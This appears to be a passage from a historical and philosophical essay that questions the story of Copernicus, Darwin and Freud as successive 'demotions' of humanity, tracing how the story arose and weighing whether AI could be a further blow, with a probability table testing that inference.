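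Ibn Ezra did not say that the centre is the worst place in the universe, though that would have been the quickest way to end the argument. Brague finds this surprising, because the more common view was that a container is worth more than its contents. The omission is also slight evidence against Brague, because an opponent as sharp as ibn Ezra would probably have called it absurd to honour the centre if every educated reader had thought so.

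The Pythagoreans had long before considered the centre the noblest place, so they put fire there instead of the Earth, which they thought wasn't good enough for it. Aristotle accused them of confusing a thing's middle point with its most honourable part, a confusion Simplicius later warned against. Brague thinks Saadia made the same mistake.

Seneca, who remarked on the all-round view from the middle, is the other difficult case. In the same passage of his essay on leisure, he says that Nature knew how beautiful she was and would have wasted her trouble without an audience. He adds that she set our heads on flexible necks so that we could follow the stars from their rising to their setting. Brague denies that this flatters man, because it is Nature who wants applause and gives her admirers comfortable seats. Stoffel develops the image into a theatre turned inside out, where the spectators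 sit on the stage and the performers circle round them with all the lights on the performers.

Seneca's nature can reasonably be read as the star of the show, but her effort would have been wasted without an audience, and humans are the only creatures who can provide one. Pico's God likewise needs someone to admire his work. Both writers treat the centre as the best place from which to do this important job, so human dignity comes from the job and not from the place.

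### Why the nobler bodies did the moving

Historians on both sides had been arguing about whether the Earth's position was high or low. Stoffel objects that they overlooked the fact that, in the old universe, the Earth stood still while everything else moved. Philosophers had ranked rest above motion since the Pythagoreans, reasoning that a thing moves to get what it lacks and rests once it has it. Copernicus repeated that immobility is nobler and more divine than change, and used this as a reason to say that the Earth moves.

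The ranking made geocentrism look improper. The Earth needs the Sun's light and warmth, while the heavens need nothing from the Earth, so one would expect the Earth to be the one that moves. Stoffel (2018), in *Comme la chair rôtie à la broche…*, traces a comparison with a cook, who turns the meat in front of the fire rather than carrying the fire around the meat, and finds it in 45 authors from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. Nicole Oresme, a French scholar and later a bishop, used it in 1377 when he set out the case for the Earth's daily rotation, an idea he eventually rejected.

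Defenders of a motionless Earth therefore had to explain why the heavens moved around the Earth to give it what it needed, rather than the Earth turning to receive it. Jean Buridan, who had taught Oresme, answered an earlier form of the argument in the 1330s. He said that the Earth could receive what it needed while staying passive, and that a perfect being properly gives its perfection to others. He added that the sky's motion is useful to the Earth's inhabitants because it carries each heavenly body over them in turn. Others said more bluntly that the Sun moves because it serves someone more important than itself.

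On this reasoning, the baseness of the Earth counts in favour of human importance. Someone who believed that the universe was well ordered, and that incorruptible bodies circled a motionless, base Earth day and night, would look for something on Earth that justified the arrangement. The historians' revision treats the vile Earth as a reason for human humility, but a medieval reader could use it as a premise in a proof that humans mattered a great deal.

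Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century bishop of Lincoln, held that the heavens move only so that human beings can keep being born until the Church has its full number of members. In his view, a heavenly sphere without a star would contribute nothing to this and would turn for no reason. Even the Earth's low position could be a benefit, because influences from every part of the sky were thought to converge on the centre. Bonaventure thought that the Earth was wonderfully fertile because it was low and small. Bartholomew the Englishman, who compiled an encyclopedia in the same century, admitted that the Earth was made of poorer stuff than the sky, but thought it made up for this by producing nobler beings, since the sky's only ornaments are stars, which feel nothing.

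Stoffel goes further, saying that geocentrists and heliocentrists alike judged the value of humankind chiefly by the Earth's rest or motion, and took little interest in its position until later. The roast comparison cannot prove that much. It shows that the reasoning was familiar for five centuries, but an author could repeat the comparison without accepting what others inferred from it. In 1634 the French writer Charles Sorel gave the usual answer, that the Sun and stars should move because they exist to light the Earth. He then remarked that such arguments about what is fitting settle nothing, because one can always find as many on the other side. Wilkins's opponents, however, clearly cared about position, since they wanted the vile Earth kept in the worst place.

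Still, Stoffel finds in *Géocentrisme, héliocentrisme, anthropocentrisme* that medieval authors quite often believed the universe was made for humans. The Earth's position did little to support this belief. He identifies the main connection between the old astronomy and human importance as the daily sight of the whole sky circling a motionless Earth, which seemed to confirm it.

### How belief in a universe made for humans lost ground

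In 1615 Benedetto Castelli, a former pupil of Galileo, reported on a meeting with the archbishop of Pisa. The archbishop's main argument against Copernicus was that God had created all things for man, so the Earth obviously could not move as the stars do. He drew a conclusion about astronomy from a belief about purpose, whereas in the dethronement story astronomers discover that the Earth moves and thereby refute that belief. Stoffel argues that the new science had to clear away the belief before people could accept that the Earth was a planet like the others.

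Galileo's *Dialogue* shows how the belief that nature exists for people made the new astronomy harder to accept. Simplicio, who speaks for the followers of Aristotle, says that hay exists for horses and horses for people. He argues that nothing on the Moon can change, because growth and decay there would be no use to anybody. Later he objects to the size of the Copernican universe, asking whom so much empty space could serve. Copernicans had to place the stars immensely far away to explain why nobody had seen the nearer ones shift against the farther ones during the year, as they should appear to if the Earth travels round the Sun.

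Salviati, Galileo's spokesman, answers with the example of a grape. The Sun does thousands of things at once, yet it ripens a single grape as thoroughly as if it had nothing else to do. The grape loses nothing by this, and would be foolish and envious to demand the Sun for itself alone. By this reasoning, God may care for human beings as much as Simplicio thinks, but it doesn't follow that everything God made must be useful to them.

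René Descartes went further, arguing that countless things exist, or once existed, that no human being has ever seen or used, so it is difficult to say that they exist for us. For all we know, he added, there are better creatures elsewhere with a stronger claim to be the purpose of the universe. He also called it "childish and absurd" to suppose that God made the Sun, which is several times larger than the Earth, only to give light to man. Aquinas had an answer to this last argument, which is again about size. The unseen things are harder for him to explain, because a star that gives no visible light and has no known effect on the Earth does not obviously serve humans.

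Descartes also attacked the method behind such claims. A thing's final cause is its purpose, as shelter is the purpose of a house. In the *Meditations* (1641), he called the search for final causes useless in physics, because he thought it rash for a limited mind to try to discover God's purposes. His argument leaves open the possibility that the universe was made for us, but it undermines Simplicio's confidence that he could tell what God had in mind by looking at a horse or at the gap beyond Saturn.

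Baruch Spinoza denied that there were any such purposes. In the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics*, published in 1677, he explained how people come to believe in them. We act to get what we want, and we know our wants better than their causes. We find eyes useful for seeing, plants for eating and the Sun for light. Since we did not make these things, we suppose that some ruler of nature made them for us, with motives like ours. When a stone falls off a roof and kills a man, people who think this way keep asking why the wind blew and why the man was passing, until they take refuge in the will of God.

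Explaining how a belief arose does not show that it is false, but Spinoza also argued separately that the universe was not made for anybody. One argument was that a God who acted for an end would lack something, and a perfect being lacks nothing. Another was that everything follows from God's nature by necessity, which rules out plans. Neither argument depends on whether Ptolemy or Copernicus was right. Few readers accepted Spinoza's idea of God, so he did not settle the matter, but he showed that one could reject the idea of a universe made for somebody without relying on astronomy.

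The new science helped weaken the belief that the world was made for humans, mostly by explaining nature through matter and motion, without reference to what the planets were for. No single discovery about the Earth's location refuted that belief. Kepler knew that the Earth moved and still called man the supreme end of the world and of all creation.

The dethronement story is nevertheless partly right, though the historians' revision tends to obscure this. Many educated people did believe that the heavens moved for human benefit, and the Sun's daily passage overhead seemed to confirm it. Heliocentrism attributed that passage to the Earth's rotation, so anyone who had taken the sky's motion as a sign of human importance lost a piece of evidence.

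Some people long resented the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. In 1800 a journalist reported that the French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier thought it more worthy of man's majesty for the Sun to take the trouble of going round him, and found it ridiculous to imagine the Earth turning "like a turkey on a spit". Mercier denied having said it, but he claimed the phrase as his own when it became popular, and later published a book against Copernicus and Newton. Stoffel quotes an acquaintance who remembered Mercier arguing that no city had ever revolved around its street lamps, because it offended him that the Earth should have to move to get its light.

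## How the story of humiliation arose

Mercier defended human pride against Copernicus, but most writers who linked Copernicus to human pride thanked him for injuring it. They began doing so in the mid-seventeenth century, about a hundred years after *De revolutionibus*, and later writers changed the story as they used it in new disputes.

### From Cyrano's cabbages to Comte

Danielson thinks the story arose some time after 1640, when Wilkins was still answering people who considered the centre the worst place in the universe. The earliest teller he names is Cyrano de Bergerac, a French satirist. In his comic voyage to the Moon, written about 1650 according to Blackwell's and published after his death, Cyrano complains of "the insufferable pride of humans", who imagine that nature exists only for them. In the same passage, quoted in the Académie de Besançon's *Cyrano de Bergerac* (2020),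 he mocks the idea that a Sun 434 times larger than the Earth shines only to ripen medlars and put heads on cabbages.

Cyrano was right that people believed this, and the archbishop of Pisa had used the belief against Copernicus in 1615. But Cyrano is mocking people here for being proud to think that nature exists for them, not for being proud to live at the center.

In Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686), a philosopher explains the new astronomy to a lady. She suspects Copernicus of disliking the Earth, since he took all the planets away from it and would have taken the Moon too if he could. The philosopher answers that he is extremely pleased with Copernicus for humbling the vanity of mankind, "who had usurped the first and best situation in the ...". In this account, the centre has become the best place, and people seized it out of vanity. Fontenelle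 could write about this cheerfully, but fifty years earlier, around the time of Galileo's trial, he could not have published such views without fear of punishment, as the philosopher A. C. Grayling points out in *What Copernicus and Darwin Did*.

Goethe later took for granted that Copernicus had demoted the Earth. He wrote that perhaps no discovery had affected the human spirit more than Copernicus's teaching, which obliged the Earth to give up the "colossal privilege" of being at the centre of the universe.

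The French philosopher Auguste Comte turned the story into an argument against religion. *Origine et constitution d'un mythe historiographique* (Stoffel, 2012) traces the story from Comte's lectures of 1835 to Freud. Comte founded positivism, which holds that science replaces theology and metaphysics as the human mind matures. He claimed that all theology rests on the idea of a universe arranged for man. He thought this idea must look absurd once people know that the Earth is a minor body circling between Venus and Mars, whose inhabitants would have as much reason to think the universe was arranged for them. He supposed that the Church had sensed this danger, and that this was the real reason for Galileo's trial.

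Comte treats the belief that humans are at the center of the universe and the belief that it exists for them as a single belief, so that refuting the first refutes the second. Copernicus and Kepler don't fit this view well, because both argued that the Earth moves and still believed that the universe was made with humans in mind. But some people did lose their faith in the way Comte expected. Camille Flammarion, whose devout mother had wanted him to be a priest, could not work out where Christ's ascension would have ended, since the direction that is up at eight in the morning is down at eight in the evening. He wrote that the Earth's orbit was the crack through which the whole Christian edifice seemed to him to collapse. Flammarion became the most popular astronomy writer in France. In his *Astronomie populaire* (1880), which the education ministry chose for public libraries, he told readers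 that Copernicus had driven the Earth from "a usurped throne".

### Darwin joins Copernicus

The idea of a series of blows dates from 1868, when the zoologist Ernst Haeckel, Darwin's chief populariser in German, published *The Natural History of Creation*. Haeckel found two errors in the book of Genesis. The "geocentric error" puts the Earth at the centre of the world, and the "anthropocentric error" makes man the intended goal of earthly creation. Haeckel wrote that Copernicus destroyed the first error and that Newton gave Copernicus's system its mechanical basis. He credited Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who proposed a theory of evolution fifty years before Darwin, with destroying the second, and Darwin with giving Lamarck's theory its mechanical basis through natural selection, though elsewhere he gave Darwin the main credit.

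Haeckel's version is more careful than Comte's. He counted two errors and two refutations, which implies that the belief in a world made for man lasted for nearly three centuries after Copernicus. Whether evolution then refuted that belief is a separate question.

Emil du Bois-Reymond, a physiologist in Berlin, made the comparison famous. In an obituary read to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 25 January 1883, he called Darwin "the Copernicus of the organic world". The occasion was routine. According to the subtitle of the reprint, *Darwin und Kopernicus* (1912), the obituary came from a report on changes in the Academy's membership, which the statutes required. But members of the royal family were in the audience, and the speech caused an uproar that Finkelstein (2019) describes in *Haeckel and du Bois-Reymond*. One conservative newspaper called the speech treasonous. Critics sent du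 Bois-Reymond his own photograph with "Look at this ape!" scribbled on the back, and the Prussian parliament argued about him for two days.

Haeckel was annoyed for another reason, and complained in print in 1892 that the speech contained no new idea, because he had worked out the comparison years before. The two men had been enemies for two decades. Du Bois-Reymond certainly knew of the book in which Haeckel had made the comparison, "History of Creation", because he had once remarked that if he wanted to read fiction he could find something better.

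The critics whom Finkelstein quotes objected to the idea that humans descended from apes, and none of them defended Ptolemy. This helps explain why comparing Darwin to Copernicus was so useful to Darwin's supporters. Everyone agreed that Copernicus had been right, so the comparison could make Darwin's opponents look like the men who had condemned Galileo.

In the translation quoted in Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, however, Du Bois-Reymond says that man had previously stood apart from the other animals and now "took his proper place at the head of his brethren", so he did not present Darwin as having lowered humanity. Other writers treated the same theory as a demotion. In 1899 the Belgian botanist Léo Errera wrote that Copernicus had reduced the proud Earth to a grain lost in the heavens and that Darwin had likewise put man back in his place. Grayling puts us "near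 the back of the queue in the biological crowd".

Friedrich Nietzsche believed the humiliation was real but did not welcome it. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he suggests that man's will to belittle himself has grown steadily since Copernicus. Man seems to be on a slope, he writes, rolling faster and faster away from the centre, perhaps into nothingness. Nietzsche denies that the defeat of theological astronomy also defeated the ascetic ideal, the religious ideal of self-denial. He adds that the pride of science lies in upholding man's hard-won self-contempt as his last claim to respect. So he suspected that people were belittling themselves because they wanted to, and that astronomy had given them an occasion to do so.

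### Freud's three blows

In 1917 Sigmund Freud placed his own work alongside that of Copernicus and Darwin. He wrote that humanity had already suffered "two great outrages upon its naive self-love". Copernicus had shown that the Earth was a speck in an enormous system, and Darwin that man was descended from animals. Freud said the third and "most bitter" blow was coming from psychology, which was showing that the ego was not master in its own house, because it received only scraps of information about what went on unconsciously in the mind.

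Earlier tellers of the story had spoken of vanity, but Freud gave it a clinical name, narcissism, and made the injury to it his subject. He also said that people had seen the Earth's central position as a guarantee of its dominant role in the universe. That is wrong as a description of what people in general believed before Copernicus, although Saadia had made a somewhat similar argument in the tenth century, and ibn Ezra had attacked him for it.

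Historians disagree about where Freud found the idea. Gabriel Finkelstein, du Bois-Reymond's biographer, told Scientific American that the 1883 obituary was the source. Freud had read du Bois-Reymond's popular essays, had hoped to study with him, and had trained in Vienna under his best friend. Stoffel instead traces the idea to Haeckel, citing a textual comparison that found clear echoes of Haeckel in Freud. Freud could easily have known both men's work, but neither man supplied the third blow.

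Freud's disciple Karl Abraham noticed that the list flattered Freud, and in a letter referred slyly to "your colleague Copernicus". Freud admitted that the list gave that impression, but left his name on it. He repeated the comparison in a 1925 essay on resistance to psychoanalysis, where it could be used against critics. If people had rejected Copernicus and Darwin out of wounded self-love, they might be rejecting Freud for the same reason. On that view, a critic who simply found the evidence for psychoanalysis weak would have had trouble being taken seriously.

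*Life-Value Narratives and the Impact of Astrobiology on Christian Ethics* (Mix, 2016) credits the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould with popularising Freud's list in 1994. In *Pale Blue Dot*, published the same year, Carl Sagan described Copernicus's theory as the first of a series of "Great Demotions". The book's title refers to a photograph that the Voyager 1 spacecraft took in 1990 from about six billion kilometres away, in which the Earth is a tiny speck. Sagan thought the picture showed the folly of human conceits, including "the delusion that we have some privileged position in the universe".

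But in the same passage he says the picture underlines our responsibility to treat one another more kindly and to "preserve and cherish" the only home we have known. The best-known modern teller of the dethronement story therefore reached almost the opposite conclusion to de Garis, who found human preoccupations pathetic in the face of the same immensity.

### How the centre became a place of honour

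Historians have offered two explanations for the story's success. The first is that its tellers made an honest mistake about the past. Copernicus put the Sun in the middle of the universe and praised it as seated there "as if on a royal throne", governing its family of planets. Danielson suspects that Copernicus was working hard to improve the reputation of a place that his readers thought low. In his view, the effort succeeded so well that people forgot the centre had ever had a bad reputation. Later writers, used to thinking of the centre as a place of honour, assumed that it had also been one when the Earth was there.

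According to Stoffel, the mistake was easy to make because hardly anyone had written down which positions in the universe were good. Astronomers recorded where the planets were, but everyone took the ranking for granted. When the spherical picture of the universe replaced the vertical one, even people who still believed in a motionless Earth gradually forgot the older ranking. Like the student with the lecture theatre, later writers judged the old universe by everyday life. Stoffel notes the irony that they criticized the ancients for projecting human habits onto the heavens while doing the same themselves.

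Aristotle put the Earth at the centre because heavy things fall. In his 1873 history of astronomy, Ferdinand Hoefer gave a different explanation. He knew that ancient astronomers had treated the Earth as a mere point compared with the heavens, and he supposed that they had given it the centre, "the place of honour", to compensate for its smallness. He also supposed that they had kept it still so that it could watch the stars file past, like a commander reviewing an army.

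This explanation allows for some real disappointment. People used both pictures for much of the seventeenth century, and Fontenelle's lady had apparently already learned to value the centre. Stoffel criticises the historians' revision for neglecting this period, when people could have been proud of being at the centre and hurt at losing that place without misreading any medieval text.

### Does the story flatter its tellers?

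The second explanation, which Danielson suggests, is that modern people repeat the story because it makes them look good. He sums up its message as "We're truly very special because we've shown that we're not so special." Stoffel likewise thinks the story gratifies human pride under the guise of humiliation. The people who tell it blame those who believed in a central Earth for vanity and credit those who rejected that belief with overcoming vanity. Danielson says he cannot yet prove this explanation.

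There is a good deal of evidence that the people who told this story did not feel humiliated themselves. Fontenelle said outright that he was pleased. Haeckel wanted credit for being the first to compare Darwin with Copernicus, and Freud placed himself beside them both.

But the people whom the story insulted often didn't resist it, which suggests that flattery wasn't the main reason for its success. In 1899 Julien Thirion, a Belgian priest and historian of science, also called the Earth's position in the old astronomy a "place of honour". When Flammarion argued that God could not have become incarnate on so small a planet, Catholic writers mostly answered that size is relative, or that God's choice gave the Earth a dignity that didn't depend on its size. Stoffel finds that Christian and anticlerical authors alike assumed that the centre had been an honour. Thirion had no reason to congratulate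 himself on escaping an ignorant Christian past, so the second explanation, flattery, doesn't apply to him. The first does, because he had grown up with the Sun in the middle like everyone else.

Flattery doesn't explain Flammarion's distress or Nietzsche's gloom either. Stoffel himself distinguishes three versions of the story: an optimistic one, in which the loss sets people free, a nostalgic one, in which it destroys something, and a resigned one. The optimistic version is plainly flattering. Someone who tells the nostalgic version may take some pride in facing hard facts, but that is a much weaker motive.

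Even a complete account of the motive would not show that the story was false, just as a doctor's vanity about a cure is not evidence of whether the patient was ill. The evidence against the story comes from what Maimonides, Aquinas, Wilkins and the others wrote about the centre. Historians who correct the story can also be proud of having caught eminent scientists in a mistake, and that doesn't weaken their evidence.

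### From a dignity of position to a dignity of intellect

Stoffel finds that the people who announced the loss of one kind of dignity usually offered another in exchange. Comte, following the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, did so openly. He granted that the Earth's motion had deeply humiliated human vanity. But he argued that if the universe had been arranged for man, it would be childish to take credit for it, since man would have contributed nothing and could only enjoy, "with a stupid inertia", the favours fate had given him. Comte thought man could instead take pride in having discovered the laws of nature and in using them to improve his condition, because this is his own work.

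Stoffel describes the change as one from a dignity that people receive to a dignity that they earn. An earned dignity can make us look better when our position is worse, because a humble position is harder to see past. Comte pointed out that detecting the Earth's motion from the Earth itself was immensely difficult, and he gave more credit to those who managed it for that reason. Stoffel wonders whether the pride that Copernicus was supposed to have driven out had simply come back in another form.

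Other writers found other replacements for humanity's central place in the universe. The philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot gave up that place in 1851, but observed that zoologists had put man at the head of the animal series through patient research, not prejudice. Even Freud left the intellect more to be proud of than he acknowledged, because however little the ego might know about its own mind, psychoanalysts could investigate that mind and report what they found.

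AI bears on this second kind of dignity. In the story as told from Fontenelle to Sagan, human beings made every humbling discovery, so they could take consolation in having found out the truth themselves. Cambria and colleagues call AI the next revolution in the series, but this one would undercut people's pride in their ability to discover, which softened the earlier losses. If machines become better than people at finding things out, anyone who has based human dignity on being the best discoverer can fall back only on the fact that people built the machines.

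Comte's argument did not strictly require people to be the best. He compared the person who discovers with the person who receives, and a discovery is still the discoverer's own work even if someone else could have made it faster, so machines cannot take away what Copernicus did. Comte would have had more trouble with a future in which people stop investigating and live on what machines find out for them. They would be enjoying a world that something else had arranged for their benefit, which he found undignified.

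## Whether later discoveries form a series of demotions

The dethronement story may be partly right even if people spread it for flattering reasons. Without Copernicus, it still includes Darwin, Freud and the astronomers of the twentieth century, whose discoveries might form a series of demotions. A discovery counts as a demotion only if it contradicts a belief on which people already based human standing. Otherwise later writers can attribute to it a humiliation that hardly anybody felt at the time, as they did with the Earth's removal from the center of the universe.

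### Darwin and the summit of the organic scale

Before Darwin, educated Europeans commonly ranked creatures on the great chain of being, which ran from God down through angels, humans, animals and plants to stones. Humans ranked first among creatures with bodies but far from first overall. The Psalms put man "a little lower than the angels", and Aquinas thought that angels outnumbered material things beyond comparison and that each angel was its own species.

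Cambria and colleagues write that earlier thought tended to place humans "at the pinnacle of creation", but this overlooks the angels, who were ranked above humans. They are more accurate when they add that people thought God had made humans directly and in his likeness, because Darwin did attack the belief in a separate creation.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that humans descend from "a hairy, tailed quadruped" that probably lived in trees. Human embryos resemble those of other animals, human bodies contain remnants of organs that other species still use, and some people have features that look like throwbacks. Naturalists had long known these facts but had learned nothing from them about human origins. Darwin thought their meaning was unmistakable once he considered them alongside the resemblances within each group of species, where those species live, and the order in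 which fossils appear.

Darwin also rejected the view, held by some naturalists, that the human mind was impressive enough to place humans in a kingdom of their own, alongside the animals and the plants. In an earlier chapter, he wrote that the mental faculties of humans and other animals "do not differ in kind, although immensely in degree". He thought even so wide a gap did not justify a separate kingdom, since the ant and the scale insect have very different mental powers and are both insects.

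So people lost the belief in a separate creation and in a difference of kind, but according to Darwin they kept their rank. A lowly origin may be embarrassing, but it does not lower man's present position. Darwin ends the book by allowing man some pride at having risen "to the very summit of the organic scale", though not by his own efforts. He thinks that having risen, instead of having started there, may give man hope of "a still higher destiny in the distant future". In the closing sentence, known for the phrase "indelible stamp of his lowly origin", he also praises man's "god-like intellect" for working out the solar system.

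A defender of the decentering argument can rightly answer that the summit was a Victorian habit of speech and that nothing in Darwin's theory supports it. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in particular surroundings, and common descent produces a branching tree with living bacteria, oaks and humans all at the tips. This tree doesn't rank species from highest to lowest, so humans lose first place, but no other species moves ahead of them. When Grayling puts us near the back of the biological queue, he still assumes a ranking that Darwin's theory doesn't support.

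Haeckel's argument that evolution refuted the belief in man as the goal of earthly creation is the best case for a real loss. How well living things fit their surroundings had been the most persuasive evidence that somebody designed them, and natural selection explained the fit without a designer. Anyone who had inferred a human purpose from that evidence could no longer do so. But natural selection does not contradict the belief that humans were the goal. Darwin wrote that our minds refuse to accept the sequence of events that produced our species "as the result of blind chance". Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, thought in 1904 that the whole vast universe might have been necessary for an orderly development of life "culminating in man" (quoted in Ellis (2011), *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*).

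Darwin still belongs on the list of demotions. Very many people had based human standing on a separate creation or on evidence of design, and for them his theory lowered it. But he did not accept that a low origin implies low worth. He wrote that he would as soon be descended from a "heroic little monkey" that risked its life to save its keeper as from a "savage" who tortures his enemies. In that passage he is full of contempt for the people of Tierra del Fuego and confidently ranks human societies, but he judges the monkey by its courage rather than by its place in the zoological series.

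### The size of the universe and the place of the Sun

Astronomers had been telling people since antiquity how small the Earth is, although in the Copernican myth, as Stoffel summarises it, people also suffered from learning this. Ptolemy wrote in *The Almagest* that the Earth "has the ratio of a point" to the sphere of the fixed stars, meaning that the Earth's size makes no measurable difference to what an observer sees. If some places on Earth were noticeably nearer to the constellations, the constellations would look larger from those places, but they look the same size from every city.

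Two centuries before Ptolemy, Cicero used the idea in the *Dream of Scipio*, on which Macrobius later wrote his commentary. In it, a Roman general looks down from the heavens, and the Earth seems so small that he is embarrassed by the Roman Empire, which covers only a speck of it. His dead grandfather advises him to stop caring about fame, and also tells him that his mind is divine and that those who serve their country have a place waiting in heaven.

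Boethius, a Roman statesman, turned the same thought into an argument in the *Consolation of Philosophy*, which he wrote in prison around 525. Philosophy, personified as a woman, reminds him that "this globe of earth is but as a point" beside the heavens, in the translation that appears in Vatican Observatory's *The Saint and the Pale Blue Dot*. She adds that only about a quarter of that point has known inhabitants, so a famous man is famous only in a very small place. *Boethius and the Consolation of Astronomy, part 2* (2020) explains that she is trying to cure his grief over his lost reputation and wealth. Medieval students read Boethius so widely that, according to the Vatican Observatory, any educated person would have known that the Earth was tiny, even one who had paid no attention in astronomy class.

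These writers took the smallness of the Earth as a reason not to chase glory, which is a much narrower and better conclusion than de Garis's. Fame consists in being known by many people in many places, so it matters how many people and places there are, whereas grief for a friend does not depend on astronomical distances.

Modern astronomers did greatly enlarge the known universe. They also stopped placing the Sun near the center of its star system, a change that resembles the popular story about Copernicus more closely than his own work does. In 1914 the English astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that the stars form a flattened, bun-shaped system in which "the Sun occupies a fairly central position". The American Institute of Physics' *From Our Galaxy to Island Universes* describes how Harlow Shapley, an American astronomer at Mount Wilson Observatory in California, showed that the Sun is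 not near the center.

Shapley measured distances using Cepheids, giant stars that brighten and fade regularly. Henrietta Leavitt had compared sixteen variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, which were all about equally far away, so the ones that looked brighter really were brighter. She noticed that these took longer to complete a cycle. Shapley calibrated her rule with nearby Cepheids whose distances astronomers had measured by other means. He could then time a remote Cepheid's cycle, work out its true brightness and compare this with how bright it looked. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so a star that looks a hundredth as bright as an identical star is ten times as far away.

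In this way, and by cruder methods where he had no Cepheids, he mapped the globular clusters, which are dense balls of many thousands of stars. He found about as many above the plane of the Milky Way as below it, but their centre was far from the Sun, towards the constellation Sagittarius. If the clusters outline the galaxy, its centre is there too. Shapley put the distance at 17 to 25 kiloparsecs (roughly 55,000 to 80,000 light years). Physics Today's *Shapley and Hubble* gives the modern figure as 8 kiloparsecs. Shapley didn't know that dust between the stars was dimming the clusters and making them seem farther away.

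Harlow Shapley thought the Milky Way, which he had estimated to be enormous, might be the entire universe, and he defended the idea in a public debate in 1920. Early in 1924 Edwin Hubble wrote to him to report a Cepheid variable star in the Andromeda nebula. By Shapley's own method, it was about a million light years away, several times farther than the outer limits he had estimated for the Milky Way. "Here is the letter that has destroyed my universe," Shapley told a colleague. Andromeda was a separate galaxy, and by the end of the decade astronomers accepted that there were innumerable others.

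Shapley thought these discoveries were humbling. In a statement that the American Institute of Physics reproduces, he lists what people successively took to be the centre of the universe, from primitive man himself to the Earth and then the Sun. He concludes that "the significance of man and the earth in the sidereal scheme has dwindled" ("sidereal" means "of the stars"). He is right if significance means the share of that scheme we occupy, but he does not explain why a smaller share would make us less important.

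Shapley also treated the centre as the better place to be, which no measurement could have shown him. *Shapley's Key Contributions to Science*, an account by his granddaughter, quotes his recollection that he first thought of the centre as remote from us, then decided that he had this the wrong way round and that "the trivial observer is far from the magnificent, star-filled center". This is the spherical picture again, with the good things in the middle. Aristotle thought that things became nobler with distance from the centre, so a follower of his could have taken Shapley's result as a promotion. Astronomers have since found that the middle of the galaxy contains a black hole with the mass of about four million suns, so living far from it is not obviously a disadvantage.

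Few people are known to have based their idea of human standing on the Sun's being in the middle of the Milky Way. Eddington and his contemporaries had put it there because their observations misled them, and some astronomers had always doubted it because a random star is unlikely to be near the centre. Wallace was an exception, since he used the Sun's supposedly central position to argue that the universe was made for life on Earth, and Shapley's work removed that premise. Hubble's discovery of other galaxies did even less to lower anyone's idea of human standing. The expansion of the universe, which he described next, has no centre, so the Earth is no worse placed than anywhere else.

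### Whether Freud's third blow is a scientific result

Freud's blow was his claim that the ego has less control over the rest of the mind than people had supposed. Even if he was right, this does not lower humanity's rank relative to anything else. As far as anyone knows, other animals understand their own motives no better than we do.

Not everyone before Freud believed that the mind understood itself. Saint Paul complained that he did the evil he did not want to do, and Spinoza thought we know our desires better than we know their causes.

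Philosophers also dispute whether Freud discovered anything. Karl Popper complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour. His example was a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of an instinct towards something admirable. Popper concluded that the theory was not science because no observation could count against it. Adolf Grünbaum thought that much of the theory was testable, but he argued that what patients say in treatment is poor evidence for it, because the analyst may have suggested the ideas to them. Neither view supports listing psychoanalysis beside astronomy and evolution as an established result.

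Cambria and colleagues defend the blow by restating it. They write that the revolutionary claim of psychoanalysis is about knowledge: "the subject is not transparent to itself". They think critics wrongly judge psychoanalysis against the ideal of a mind with full access to its own reasons. The restated claim is much more plausible, but it leaves out most of what was distinctively Freud's.

Experimental psychologists have supported the modest claim without using Freud's theory. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered. People evidently do not always know why they choose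 what they choose. This scientific result may slightly lower our view of ourselves, but it is not a blow on the scale of Copernicus's, as Freud's list required.

### From three cases to a fourth

The third step of the decentering argument is that the pattern will continue and that intelligence will be the next privilege humans lose. This is an induction from past cases, and those cases are weak evidence for it.

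People chose the discoveries in this series because they fit it. Freud, for instance, put his own work after Darwin's. A fair sample from the history of science would also include discoveries that made our position look more unusual. In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold based their steady-state theory on the principle that the universe looks much the same at all times as well as in all places, so that no period of its history is special. Astronomers then found that the universe had been very different in the past, and that for a long time it could not have contained planets or life. We live in one of the periods when life is possible. By the standards that make Shapley's result a demotion, this discovery would count as a promotion, though nobody lists it as one.

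The cases also concern different properties. Copernicus and Shapley dealt with location, Darwin with ancestry and Freud with self-knowledge. Together they do not form a series of declines in a single respect, and they give no reason to expect that humans will be surpassed in another, such as intellectual ability.

Finally, the people who count demotions have no fixed standard for them. Du Bois-Reymond thought Darwin's theory put man at the head of his brethren, while Errera thought it put him back in his place. Wilkins's opponents thought Copernicus honoured the Earth too much, while Fontenelle thanked him for humbling it.

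A simple calculation shows how much depends on such choices. Laplace worked out a rule for predicting the next result from a run of earlier ones. Suppose that each case has the same unknown chance of being a demotion, that the cases are independent, and that every value of the chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. If *s* of the *n* cases so far were demotions, the probability that the next one will be is

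(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

It is as if one had begun with two imaginary cases, one of each kind. With no real cases, the rule gives 1/2.

| Scoring | Demotions (*s*) | Cases (*n*) | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, Darwin and Freud all count as demotions | 3 | 3 | 4/5 |
| Copernicus no longer counts as one | 2 | 3 | 3/5 |
| The same, with one contrary case added | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
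| The same, and Freud no longer counts either | 1 | 4 | 1/3 |
| The original three, with Shapley and Hubble added as demotions | 5 | 5 | 6/7 |

The calculation tests how sensitive the induction is to the way historical episodes are judged and counted, so its figures should not be read as estimates. The induction fails this test. Changing the judgment about Copernicus and adding one contrary case returns the probability to 1/2, its value before any historical evidence was considered. Someone who prefers a higher figure can get one by dividing the growth of the known universe into more episodes.

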